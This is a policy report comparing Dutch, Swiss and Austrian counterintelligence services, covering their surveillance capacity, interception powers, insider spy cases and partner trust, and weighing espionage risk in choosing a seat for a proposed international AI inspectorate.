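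### How many people it takes to follow a spy

Following one trained intelligence officer day and night may take 21 people with a team of four on duty, or about 32 with a team of six. One watcher is not enough, because the officer will notice the same face behind him. These estimates assume that a watcher with a 40-hour contract has 32 hours a week for the street, after holidays, illness, training and writing reports, so filling each place on the team for all 168 hours of the week takes 5.25 people. They are not a service's own figures, but security officials in Europe have often mentioned 20 or more people for following one terrorism suspect.

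Following N people requires a staff of S = N × k × H / h, where k is the number of watchers on duty for each person followed, H the hours of coverage per week and h the hours each watcher can work on the street per week. The table applies this formula to Switzerland, where the FIS suspected about 73 Russians of being intelligence officers in 2023.

| Whom the FIS follows | Team on duty | Hours per week | Watchers needed | Share of about 450 staff |
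|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 6 | 168 | 2,300 | 511% |
| All 73 | 4 | 168 | 1,533 | 341% |
| All 73 | 4 | 30 | 274 | 61% |
| 25 of them | 4 | 30 | 94 | 21% |
| 3 of them | 4 | 168 | 63 | 14% |

The FIS cannot follow every suspected Russian officer day and night. Even if all its analysts, managers and technicians joined in, it could follow only about 21. If the same share of its staff worked on counter-espionage as at the DSN, it would have 72 people for the job. They could follow three officers, but that would leave almost nobody to read the reports.

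Austria's position is probably worse. Public estimates of the number of Russian officers in Vienna range from about 60 to 250. With teams of four, watching them would require 1,260 watchers at the low end and 5,250 at the high end. If the 1,260 came from the 16 per cent of DSN staff who work on espionage, the DSN would need nearly 8,000 employees.

In practice no service tries to follow everyone all the time. Some of the 73 Russians are probably technicians who rarely meet anybody. Others spend most of the day inside the mission, and a camera across the street can record when they leave. If the FIS follows people only for the 30 hours a week when they are out and might meet a source, as the third row of the table assumes, the need falls by more than four-fifths. A service can also protect the likely targets directly, for instance by teaching an organisation's translators to recognise an approach.

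However, the calculation covers only officers from one country whom the FIS already suspected. It omits Chinese officers, visitors who stay for two days, and anyone whose cover has kept them from notice. It also treats all watchers as equally skilled. The MIVD noticed the four Russians within about a day of their arrival, while they were preparing to attack the OPCW's network, and it presumably did so without following every Russian who landed at Schiphol.

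Expulsions also save a lot of surveillance work. With teams of four, following the 17 Russian intelligence officers whom the Netherlands expelled in March 2022 would have required 357 people, about 12 per cent of the two Dutch services' staff. Switzerland has far fewer intelligence staff but has accepted a larger known Russian presence.

### Powers to intercept and search

With a telephone tap, a few analysts can keep track of someone whom 21 people would otherwise have to follow. International law protects a diplomat's correspondence and an organisation's official lines, so interception is most useful against agents, unaccredited officers and the private phones of employees without full immunity.

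The Dutch services have wide powers under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. They may tap phones, hack computers, secretly search homes and intercept large volumes of internet traffic from cables. Before using the most intrusive methods, they need a minister's permission and the agreement of an independent board, the TIB. A second body, the CTIVD, checks what they then do. Slightly more voters opposed the Act than supported it in an advisory referendum in March 2018, but it took effect that May.

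Disputes since then have concerned the speed of approval and the data of people who are not under suspicion. The services complained that hackers changed servers faster than the TIB could approve requests. A temporary law of 2024 therefore replaced some of the TIB's prior approval with CTIVD checks during operations, for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, had resigned in 2022 in protest at this plan. Also in 2022, the CTIVD ordered the services to delete five large datasets they had kept unlawfully. These disputes matter to international organisations in The Hague because those cables may carry some of their traffic.

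In Switzerland, the FIS has been able to tap phones, hack into computers and secretly search premises since the Intelligence Service Act took effect in September 2017. It needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court and the defence minister, who first consults two cabinet colleagues. Swiss law allows most of the same methods as Dutch law, but the FIS has to convince more people for each request. In late 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the interception of radio and cable traffic lacked adequate safeguards for people's rights, and it gave parliament five years to improve the law.

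Austria's DSN has the narrowest powers. Krone's *Terroristen kommunizieren nicht per Brief* reports the interior ministry's argument that the DSN could not read encrypted messages until 2025. That July, parliament passed a law that lets it install software on a suspect's phone and copy messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The DSN may do this to prevent espionage or serious attacks on the constitutional order, but only if other methods have failed or would be useless, and in no more than 30 cases a year.

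The DSN must first submit each case to the legal protection commissioner, an independent official who reviews its methods. The Federal Administrative Court must then approve the surveillance, generally for three months at most, and the DSN must delete irrelevant messages, according to Kosmo's *Wie privat bleibt WhatsApp?*. An allowance of thirty cases is small for a service that also has to prevent terrorism. If ten Russian handlers in Vienna ran three agents each, monitoring those agents could use up the whole allowance.

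The power also exists only in law so far. In June 2026 the DSN's director, Sylvia Mayer, told the Constitutional Court that the service wanted to buy commercial software but had not yet opened the tender, according to *Messenger-Überwachung auf dem Prüfstand* in Unzensuriert, a news site close to the right-wing FPÖ. The DSN could install the program by getting the suspect to click on a link or by exploiting a flaw in the phone. The law does not allow an officer to install it by hand, for instance while a translator's phone is in her locker.

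The court may still strike the law down. Kurier's *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026) reported on 22 June, the day of the hearing, that more than 60 members of parliament from the FPÖ and the Greens had challenged the law because they feared massive interference with fundamental rights. In late November the court said it would continue deliberating. It annulled an earlier law on reading encrypted messages in 2019, but parliament has since changed some of the rules.

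The applicants' lawyer, Michael Rohregger, argued that the state would have to keep quiet about flaws that criminals and foreign services could also exploit. This objection is particularly strong in Vienna, where foreign services want to read the messages of inspectors and delegates. If the DSN conceals a flaw from the manufacturer in order to read one agent's messages, the inspectors' and delegates' phones remain vulnerable too.

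Another, less controversial part of the 2025 law may help sooner. It lets the DSN delay police action when continuing its own work matters more. The Dutch made such a choice when they let the Russians targeting the OPCW switch on their equipment before stepping in.

Austrian police normally need a prosecutor, a judge's approval and suspicion of a crime to search a flat. It is doubtful whether selling IAEA papers is a crime, so it is also doubtful whether police can search the seller's home for them. The espionage bill now before parliament would therefore help investigators from the start of a case.

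### Spies and leaks inside the services

Austria has by far the worst record. On 20 May 2026, a Vienna jury convicted Egisto Ott, a former chief inspector at the BVT, of spying for Russia, abuse of office, corruption and other offences. It acquitted him of fraud and some lesser charges, according to 5min.at's *Schuldsprüche im Fall Egisto Ott*. The court sentenced him to four years and one month in prison, after taking off four months because the case had lasted so long.

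According to Trend, the jury found that Ott had looked people up in police databases for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and passed on the results, partly for money. The people he looked up included Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian journalist who investigates Russian intelligence, and an FSB officer who had broken with Moscow. The jury also found that Ott had passed on the phones of three senior interior ministry officials, which had fallen into the water on a boat trip in 2017. The phones reached the FSB through Jan Marsalek, a former manager of the payments company Wirecard who is now a suspected Russian agent.

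The jury also concluded that Ott had given Russian intelligence a laptop with another EU country's secrets, allegedly for €20,000. After a Russian agent shot a Chechen exile in Berlin in August 2019, Ott wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong, so that Russian services could kill people more effectively. Ott denies everything and says he is the victim of an intrigue. He said that a superior had assigned him some of the research for a Western partner service, but the jury did not believe him. Ott appealed the verdict and the sentence, and the prosecutors appealed only the sentence. The appeals were still pending in July, so the conviction was not yet final.

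In February 2018, while Russia was allegedly receiving this material, Austrian police raided the BVT after an anonymous dossier made accusations against its officials. A unit that normally dealt with street crime seized data at the agency. An appeal court later found most of the searches unlawful. *Causa BVT* (Lindorfer, 2026) reports that all the proceedings against those officials ended without a conviction.

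In July 2026, prosecutors charged Ott and his former superior Martin Weiss with breach of secrecy over this dossier. They say Ott sent a journalist 26 pages in the summer of 2017, using information from Weiss. The pages included the names and jobs of interior ministry staff and a claim that a BVT official had given blank North Korean passports to South Korean intelligence. Ott has always denied being the author. The charge carries up to three years in prison. Neither man is charged with writing the dossier for Russia. News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026) reported that Weiss was in Dubai, out of reach of the Austrian courts, and that the trial was expected in the autumn.

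The BVT no longer exists, but the DSN took over many of its staff. A DSN employee was later suspended over database queries, and a parliamentary committee asked the oversight commission to examine the case. A speaker in the upper house said the service had discovered one employee before anything happened, and cited this as proof that its safeguards worked (Bundesrat, 2025). If this was the suspended employee, the DSN acted much faster than the authorities did with Ott, whom they investigated for nine years. But the commission's findings are not public.

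Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof Österreich) found that the interior ministry had sensible rules on access to secrets and followed them in the cases it sampled. But background checks did not cover everyone with knowledge of sensitive parts of the security service. The court could not judge whether the controls would remain effective after the audit.

Switzerland's best-known leak began with the FIS cyber team's work with Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software. The two exchanged data from 2015 to 2020, according to Swissinfo's *The Russia affair in the Swiss secret service*, which draws on a secret internal report of 2021. The head of the team, whom the article calls W., considered the company essential because the FIS lacked the expertise to detect hackers by itself. The team listed nine contacts at Kaspersky but did not document its dealings with them as the rules required.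 W. wrote to them from a private email address and in one chat asked for data to be collected as "just a present" for a company.

A friendly service told the Swiss that an FIS employee had passed information through Kaspersky to Russia's GRU. The information included classified material about Russian intelligence officers who had been in The Hague in March 2018. The GRU team that targeted the OPCW arrived only in April, so the material may have concerned other people, or the month may be wrong. The friendly service feared that the leak could lead to deaths.

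W. rejects the allegations through his lawyer, who says he was not accused of anything in the internal inquiry. Kaspersky denies improper ties to any government. Grozev calls the affair espionage for Russia, but the published evidence is not enough to tell whether W. meant to help Moscow or carelessly traded data to get better data in return. The FIS could not establish exactly what its team had handed over. When W. left, he kept his laptop for more than three months, and his team overwrote it several times after he returned it.

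The FIS's slow response may be more worrying than the contacts. The first warning from a partner came in September 2018, but the FIS did not remove W. from its offices until December 2020. In 2024 its supervisory authority was surprised that the cyber team still worked without a second person checking its actions. The FIS has since changed the team's management and rules, and the authority accepted in January 2025 that management had improved. The defence minister, Martin Pfister, still ordered another inquiry in 2025.

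The Dutch services have no publicly known case like Ott's in recent years, but Dutch secrets have leaked. In 2023, police arrested an analyst at the national counterterrorism coordinator's office on suspicion of passing state secrets to Morocco. The office is separate from the AIVD and MIVD but receives their reports, so a leak there can expose their work. In September 2024, hackers stole the work contact details of almost the entire Dutch police force. The AIVD and MIVD later attributed the theft to a Russian group that nobody had publicly identified before.

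### Do partner services still share secrets?

A small service depends heavily on partners. If Poland has already identified an intelligence officer who is now applying for an Austrian visa, one message saves Austria's DSN months of surveillance. Partners rarely announce that they have stopped sending such messages, so their trust in a service is hard to measure.

After the raid on the BVT, foreign services had to assume that outsiders might have seen the information they had shared with Austria, and several restricted cooperation. The BVT also withdrew from working groups of the Club de Berne, an informal circle of European security services. Austria therefore created the DSN partly to leave the old name behind. A speaker in the upper house said in October 2025 that cooperation was possible again. Unabhängige Kontrollkommission Verfassungsschutz reports only that cooperation with foreign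 partners exists.

An oversight body's finding that a service still cooperates with foreign partners is weak evidence that those partners share valuable intelligence with it. In the Kaspersky affair, two important partners threatened to end cooperation with the FIS if W. stayed. Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that in such cases cooperation often continues formally while partners stop sharing anything valuable. A Swiss or Austrian service in that position would still attend the meetings, so its oversight body would find that cooperation exists.

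Help with a live operation, such as Britain's support for the MIVD against the Russian team at the OPCW, is better evidence. The Dutch also have valuable information to offer. They gained access to a Russian state hacking group's network in 2014 and warned the Americans about its attacks. But in October 2025 the heads of the AIVD and MIVD said they had become more careful about what they shared with American services. A Dutch host might lose some American help if Washington also becomes more careful about sharing.

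The Ott verdict reminds Austria's partners what happened to an EU country's secrets in Vienna, but it also shows that Austrian prosecutors will expose a spy in the country's own security service even when the details are embarrassing. Which matters more to those partners will probably depend on whether the DSN can keep secrets now.

### What the services have achieved

The Netherlands has the strongest public record. It stopped a GRU operation against the OPCW, kept a Russian officer out of the International Criminal Court and expelled 17 intelligence officers at once. These cases required different skills, from street surveillance to unmasking a false identity, so one team's luck is unlikely to explain them all.

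Austria's recent record is better than its reputation. It has expelled eight Russians since March 2025 and refused dozens of visas. However, its foreign ministry consults the security services about every proposed ambassador and military attaché but only some other newcomers, according to Rechnungshof Österreich. An intelligence officer who arrives as a second secretary may therefore enter without the ministry consulting the DSN. The DSN can obtain data on accredited people from the ministry on request, but by then the officer is already in Vienna.

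Switzerland screens thousands of names a year, which looks more systematic, but few successes are public. The FIS recommended refusing only seven accreditations in 2021 and 2022 together, and investigators never identified the spies at the Geneva hotel. The Dutch, not the Swiss, stopped the GRU team that was apparently heading for the Spiez laboratory. The FIS may have other, undisclosed successes.

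On the available evidence, the Dutch services are clearly the most capable. The Austrian and Swiss services are harder to rank. Switzerland's FIS has broader powers than Austria's DSN and has suffered no penetration as grave as Ott's, but it took more than two years to act on warnings about its own cyber team. The DSN is growing quickly from a very low base, and the Constitutional Court could still take away its most important new power before the DSN has used it.

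## What would foreign services want from an AI inspectorate?

Governments have not yet agreed to create an AI inspectorate, but researchers have published several designs for one. What a spy could steal would depend heavily on which design governments choose.

### What researchers have proposed

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would initially form an executive council, and a technical body under it would coordinate the inspections. The article that sets up this body does not specify where it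 would be based.

The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computing needed. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it started.

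Governments would also have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would give the technical body a register of each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site. But the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and the government would have to supply them. The technical body would have to pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

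*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a much lighter design. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor data centres remotely and inspect only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, its inspectors might examine just a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring, and would leave with little more than the result of that check.

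Other papers add methods that could fit either design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras, searches for undeclared clusters and an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with its declared plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are doing forbidden work. Its inspectors work for a verification authority, which could be a technical body staffed by people from certain signatory countries.

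An agreement might also do without an international inspectorate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, as perhaps the closest precedent. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union each verified the other's compliance. If Washington and Beijing copied that arrangement, there might be no international staff and no headquarters to locate. START also let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and a state that left an AI treaty this way would keep what its inspectors had learned.

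### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The US may have little to report because, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents.

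On 19 November, Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

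China has founded its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The number of signatories has since risen to 38. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists sharing technology and coordinating national strategies among the organisation's tasks, but not inspections. The United States is not a member, although China's ambassador in Washington has invited it to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

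A French-led declaration of 9 November comes closer to verification. Its signatories, including Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Anthropic and OpenAI, support independent assessments of AI models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But the declaration is voluntary, and the public repository it promises would contain only non-sensitive information about risk assessments (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Foreign services could read that information online without having to spy for it.

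Governments therefore seem unlikely to create an inspectorate with real powers soon. If they did create one modelled on the draft treaty, it would hold far more sensitive material than any of these initiatives does.

### What a spy could steal

The register of chips would interest any government that wanted to sabotage another country's AI industry. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow states, as a last resort, to disable data centres used to break it, by cyberattack or military force. A state that wanted to attack data centres without good cause would find their addresses in the register. Companies could use the register to work out how much computing power their competitors have.

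The draft's commentary estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own, so a leak would mainly expose smaller ones. Owners of these smaller sites could respond by moving the chips elsewhere, while owners of large data centres could only improve security on site.

Inspection plans lose their value within days, but an early leak could ruin an inspection. Under the draft, a country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may watch the site in the meantime. A developer who hears about the inspection a week earlier can stop a training run, move the model elsewhere and delete the logs before anyone is watching. Removing this evidence is easier than cleaning up a nuclear site, where traces of uranium may remain on surfaces for years.

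After a leak, the inspectorate could pick another date, but it might never recover any evidence deleted in the meantime. It would also have used one of the 20 such inspections the draft allows per country each year. Nobody would need to steal the plans for inspecting a site in the United States or China, because both governments would have to approve every challenge inspection. Each would therefore know in advance about an inspection on its own territory and could veto it.

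Copies of AI models would probably be the most valuable thing in the inspectorate's building. A model consists mainly of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive or take about two and a quarter hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Under the draft, a company that used more than 10²² FLOP to improve its best existing model might have to hand over a copy of the whole model. This is because the reporting rule also covers further training of older models, which the draft permits up to 10²³ FLOP. These copies might be more worth stealing than new models, which the draft limits to 10²⁴ FLOP, less than was used to train some models already available in 2025.

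Nobody can recall a stolen copy of an AI model. Today its value would fall quickly, because developers keep releasing better models. A treaty that stopped new releases would also stop the stolen model from going out of date. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and the treaty would make the chips harder to hide.

Inspectors who spend months in a data centre also learn about its security. They see which areas the cameras miss and how the monitoring equipment connects to the network. A foreign service could steal their notes and use them to break into the laboratory, where it might find much more than the inspectorate holds. The company can correct most of these weaknesses within weeks, but only if the inspectorate notices the theft and tells the company.

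The draft also mentions equipment on the chips that would let the executive council switch them off remotely. Anyone who stole the shutdown codes could shut down data centres in several countries at once. If the engineers had planned for such a theft, they could issue new codes; otherwise the owners might have to replace the chips.

Employees who report violations have the most to lose personally. The draft offers them confidential channels, anonymous if they wish, and asylum for them and their families. It prohibits disclosing their identities unless strictly necessary. Yet it also requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives. Read literally, that requirement could send a Chinese engineer's complaint about a Chinese laboratory to the Chinese government.

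Treaty drafters could add an exception, but governments and employers would still have reason to steal the reports. Even an anonymous report may help them identify its source if it describes a meeting that only six people attended. Asylum helps an engineer who can still leave the country, but there may be no remedy for one who is already in prison. Colleagues who hear about the arrest are unlikely to report anything themselves.

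Governments would also send the inspectorate tips from their own intelligence services, as they have given the IAEA satellite images and documents on Iran. A government whose tip leaked would probably share less in future.

### How the IAEA and the OPCW protect secrets

The IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", according to a safeguards document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Employees may share confidential information only with the Director General and colleagues he has authorised to see it for their safeguards work.

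The chemical-weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has more detailed rules, and many of them limit how much there is to steal. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only what they need and must not record anything unrelated they happen to see. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Where practical, the organisation keeps its files in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Director-General can waive their immunity for serious breaches.

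Under OPCW rules, a government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about its territory. This gives the government time to raise concerns about the person, but its intelligence service also learns whom to approach.

An AI inspectorate could adopt the OPCW's practice of leaving papers at the inspected plant. Inspectors would test a model on the developer's premises and take away only the results. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data, but it departs from this principle by letting the technical body ask for copies of the model.

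The comparison with nuclear and chemical inspections has limits, mainly because software can be copied whole. A country that steals the plans of a uranium enrichment plant still has to build the plant, which takes years and equipment that other countries may notice it buying. A stolen model works as soon as it is loaded onto suitable chips, and its owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. The inspectorate would also find it hard to disguise which data centre a file refers to, since only a few are very large.

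Private ownership has also been a problem for inspections in other industries. An older paper from IAI, an Italian research institute, describes the chemical industry's worries about its business secrets. In the United States, the nuclear regulator NRC weighs a company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. But an AI company's main product may also be a military asset, so its commercial rivals and foreign armed forces would want the same file.

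The OPCW's rules would do little to reassure such a company. They let the state that supplies information designate it as confidential, so a company depends on its government to ask for protection. The OPCW is not liable if its staff leak the information. Under similar rules, a laboratory could not recover its losses from the inspectorate if the inspectorate's staff leaked a model worth billions of dollars.

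### Which threats depend on the seat

The choice of host affects some of these thefts much more than others.

| Threat | Where it happens | How much the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches to staff | Mostly in the seat city | A lot: refuse or expel officers, prosecute agents |
| Interception from nearby roofs, flats and cars | Near offices and homes | A lot, except inside foreign missions |
| Watching inspectors and visitors | Offices, hotels, the airport | A lot |
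| Spying by the host itself | The host's territory and cables | Everything: it can choose not to |
| Remote intrusion | Anywhere with an internet connection | A little: warn beforehand, help afterwards |
| Member states' own nationals on the staff | Inside the inspectorate | Very little |
| Theft during an inspection | The inspected country | Almost nothing |
| Theft from governments that receive the files | Their capitals | Almost nothing |

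Recruiting an employee usually takes months of meetings, so a foreign service benefits from having officers in the city where she lives. It could also approach her on holiday or through relatives in her home country, where the host state cannot protect her. Physical surveillance depends more on where the inspectorate is based. Someone who sees four chip specialists leave for the airport with their equipment can guess that an inspection is coming without reading any plans. A camera opposite the entrance might also record a laboratory employee who has come to report a violation.

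The inspectorate would depend mainly on its own defences against remote intrusion, as the International Criminal Court did in 2023. It could sensibly keep models and informants' names on computers with no outside connection. A thief would then need someone inside the building, and the host country could do more to stop the theft.

Member states that place their own nationals on the staff may not need to recruit spies there. Under the draft, inspectors at training sites would represent the United States and China, so reporting to Beijing might be part of a Chinese inspector's job. Secretly copying an American model for a Chinese company would be spying. The host country could prosecute or expel an inspector it caught doing this, subject to his immunity, but it would have no say in his appointment. The inspectorate could make such theft harder by logging every access to its files and requiring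 two people of different nationalities to open the most sensitive ones.

Sharing the files widely would also make the choice of seat less important. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the inspectorate and two governments hold the same file and that each has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. A safer seat that cut the inspectorate's risk to 1 per cent would lower that chance to 10.7 per cent. If 20 governments held copies instead of two, the same improvement would lower it only from 65.9 to 64.5 per cent.

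## How much should counterintelligence weigh in choosing the inspectorate's seat?

Governments choosing a seat for an international organisation mostly compare buildings, rents, flights and schools. The risk of spying has played little visible part, even in contests to host bodies that would hold military secrets.

### How governments have chosen seats

In May 1992, Austria, the Netherlands and Switzerland were competing to host the chemical-weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Chemical-Weapons Group Seeking a Home*. Austria flew the treaty's negotiators to Vienna and offered to pay for a new headquarters. Its officials claimed that Austria would be the most impartial host because it was closer to the East than Switzerland and, unlike the Netherlands, was not in NATO. The Swiss cited their neutrality and the organisations already in Geneva. The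 Dutch said their country was one of the cheapest in Europe.

The winning Dutch offer, printed in FAS's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, included a free office building for up to five years, then three rent-free years in a new tower, and free training for 100 to 150 candidate inspectors, mainly from developing countries. The offer has headings for immunities, buildings, laboratory work, social security and employment, but none for security.

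Swiss officials later admitted that they had lost an earlier bid partly because they arrogantly assumed Geneva would win, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to become home of new biological weapons agency*. For the proposed biological weapons agency, which governments never created, they offered five years without rent, a free plot of land and an interest-free loan for construction. In 1999 the negotiators, known as the BWC Ad Hoc Group, drafted a questionnaire for candidate hosts. The questionnaire covered crime rates, attacks on diplomats, police guards and the price of a Big Mac, but not espionage.

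A more recent contest, to host the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), had published criteria. Nine cities applied, including Vienna (Council of the EU, 2023). The European Commission's *Application process for hosting the Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Authority* (2023) lists how soon the offices would be ready, transport, schools, jobs and medical care for families, and geographical balance. Security was part of the office criterion, which required the host to offer secure computer networks and isolated rooms where analysts could work on sensitive financial data.

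The criteria also required assessing how well each country dealt with money laundering, based on public evidence such as reports by the FATF, an international body that evaluates countries' controls. The founders of an AI inspectorate could similarly ask how well each candidate deals with espionage. They would have less evidence, because no international body publishes comparable evaluations of counterintelligence. The Commission also published the applications to host AMLA, and applicants had to leave confidential information out of them. Under such a rule, a security service could hardly explain how it would protect a new organisation.

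Frankfurt won a majority in the first round of voting, after public hearings, according to the European Parliament's *Frankfurt will be the home of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority*. Before the vote, RUSI's *The European Anti-Money Laundering Authority's Headquarters Dilemma* had warned that behind-the-scenes agreements could well decide the location despite the criteria, and the result doesn't show whether they did.

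Hosts compete because organisations bring money. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament said that the more than 50 organisations in Vienna bring over €1.7 billion in value added and more than 16,000 jobs. That averages roughly €34 million and 320 jobs per organisation, although a large one such as the IAEA must account for far more. A host expecting this kind of return can afford to promise more than free furniture.

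### Has anyone offered to host an AI inspectorate?

No government appears to have offered to host the inspectorate. China already hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but inspections are not among its listed tasks. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia among its founders. Switzerland will hold an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swiss officials could use it to propose Geneva as the seat, but they have not announced plans to do so.

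Few authors discuss the location of an AI body. Guerreschi, in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, argues for basing one in Geneva because nearly all UN members have missions there and the city has a tradition of neutral negotiation. He adds that the new agencies would bring thousands of jobs. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency and saw that month's UN meetings in Geneva as a chance to start building it, which is different from proposing to base it there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the structure and powers of a verification agency to later research.

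None of these papers appears to consider the host's counterintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses espionage as a membership problem, because American and allied fears of Chinese spying could keep China out of an international AI agency. The choice of seat might affect this, since governments may be more willing to accept a rival as a member if they trust the host to protect their secrets.

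### Why it could matter more than the rent

The value of a safer host depends on what the inspectorate keeps in its building. Let p be the chance of a serious theft in a given year, s the share of that risk that depends on the seat, d the fraction of that share that a safer host would remove, and L the loss from a theft. The safer host is worth V = p × s × d × L a year.

Suppose p is 5 per cent, s is 40 per cent and d is one half, all invented numbers. If the inspectorate holds a copy of an AI model whose theft would cost $1 billion, V is $10 million a year. The Dutch offered the OPCW up to 18,000 square metres at $250 per square metre after the free years. If that was the annual rent, the whole building would have cost $4.5 million a year at 1992 prices, so the better host would be worth more than twice as much as free offices.

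If inspectors only check a few chips and leave with little more than the result, the worst loss might be $20 million. V would then fall to $200,000, and it would make sense to choose the city with the better offices. Governments should therefore decide what the inspectorate will hold before choosing its seat.

Counterintelligence also deserves a high weight for reasons other than money. If the names of employees who report violations leaked, the harm couldn't sensibly be priced, and no host could undo an arrest in another country. Weak protection could also prevent governments from creating the inspectorate. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have at least as much reason to lobby against an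 inspectorate they expected to leak.

### The host may be the spy

A service that can catch foreign spies can also spy on the organisation it protects. The best-documented warning is the case of Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries under the guise of Swiss neutrality. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and could read what its customers encrypted, according to Swissinfo.

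*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, found that from autumn 1993 Switzerland's foreign intelligence service of the time had reliable information that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. According to the report, the Swiss service then began collecting technical details of the encryption and lists of customers so that it could break the weak machines itself. It later benefited from an "information collaboration", according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020).

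The Swiss government blamed the intelligence service and its successor. It said a small circle of their leaders had kept the operation secret, so that it "escaped political control", according to a report on the website of radio station 93.9 The Game. If so, a minister could have promised in good faith, but wrongly, that Switzerland did not exploit its customers' trust.

The affair concerned machines sold to foreign governments. The published findings do not show that Swiss intelligence used them against organisations in Geneva, but most of the governments that bought them have missions there, and some delegates may have used the machines to send messages home.

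A host with a weak security service is not necessarily safer. Switzerland's service was small, and it benefited from an operation that much larger foreign services had built. A service that depends on partners for tips may be more tempted to give them access to an organisation in return. The founders would do better to require independent checks on the host's service, and the inspectorate should buy only encryption that outside experts can examine, whatever the supplier's nationality.

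### Would the United States and China both accept the host?

The Netherlands is a strong protector largely because of its alliances. Britain trusted the Dutch, so it helped them catch the Russian officers beside the OPCW. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the same services would warn the inspectorate as quickly about an American operation as about a Chinese one. The Dutch government also restricts the Dutch company ASML's exports of chip-making machines to China, so Beijing might regard the Netherlands as a party to the dispute that the inspectorate is meant to help settle.

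The OPCW has worked in The Hague since the 1990s with both Russia and China as members. Austria pointed to Dutch NATO membership in 1992, but the signatories still chose The Hague. The chemical-weapons treaty had many important parties, however, while an AI agreement might depend on two, the United States and China. If either refused a host, that host's strengths on other criteria could not make up for it.

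Neutral states have weaknesses too. Austria is outside NATO but in the EU, and it shares a listening station with the United States. Switzerland is in neither, but after the Crypto AG revelations the Neue Zürcher Zeitung wrote that the country had to dispel doubts about its credibility as a mediator, according to Swissinfo. American officials might also object to both countries because of the large number of Russian intelligence officers there. China and the United States could hardly expect each other to accept a seat on their own soil, such as in Shanghai or Washington.

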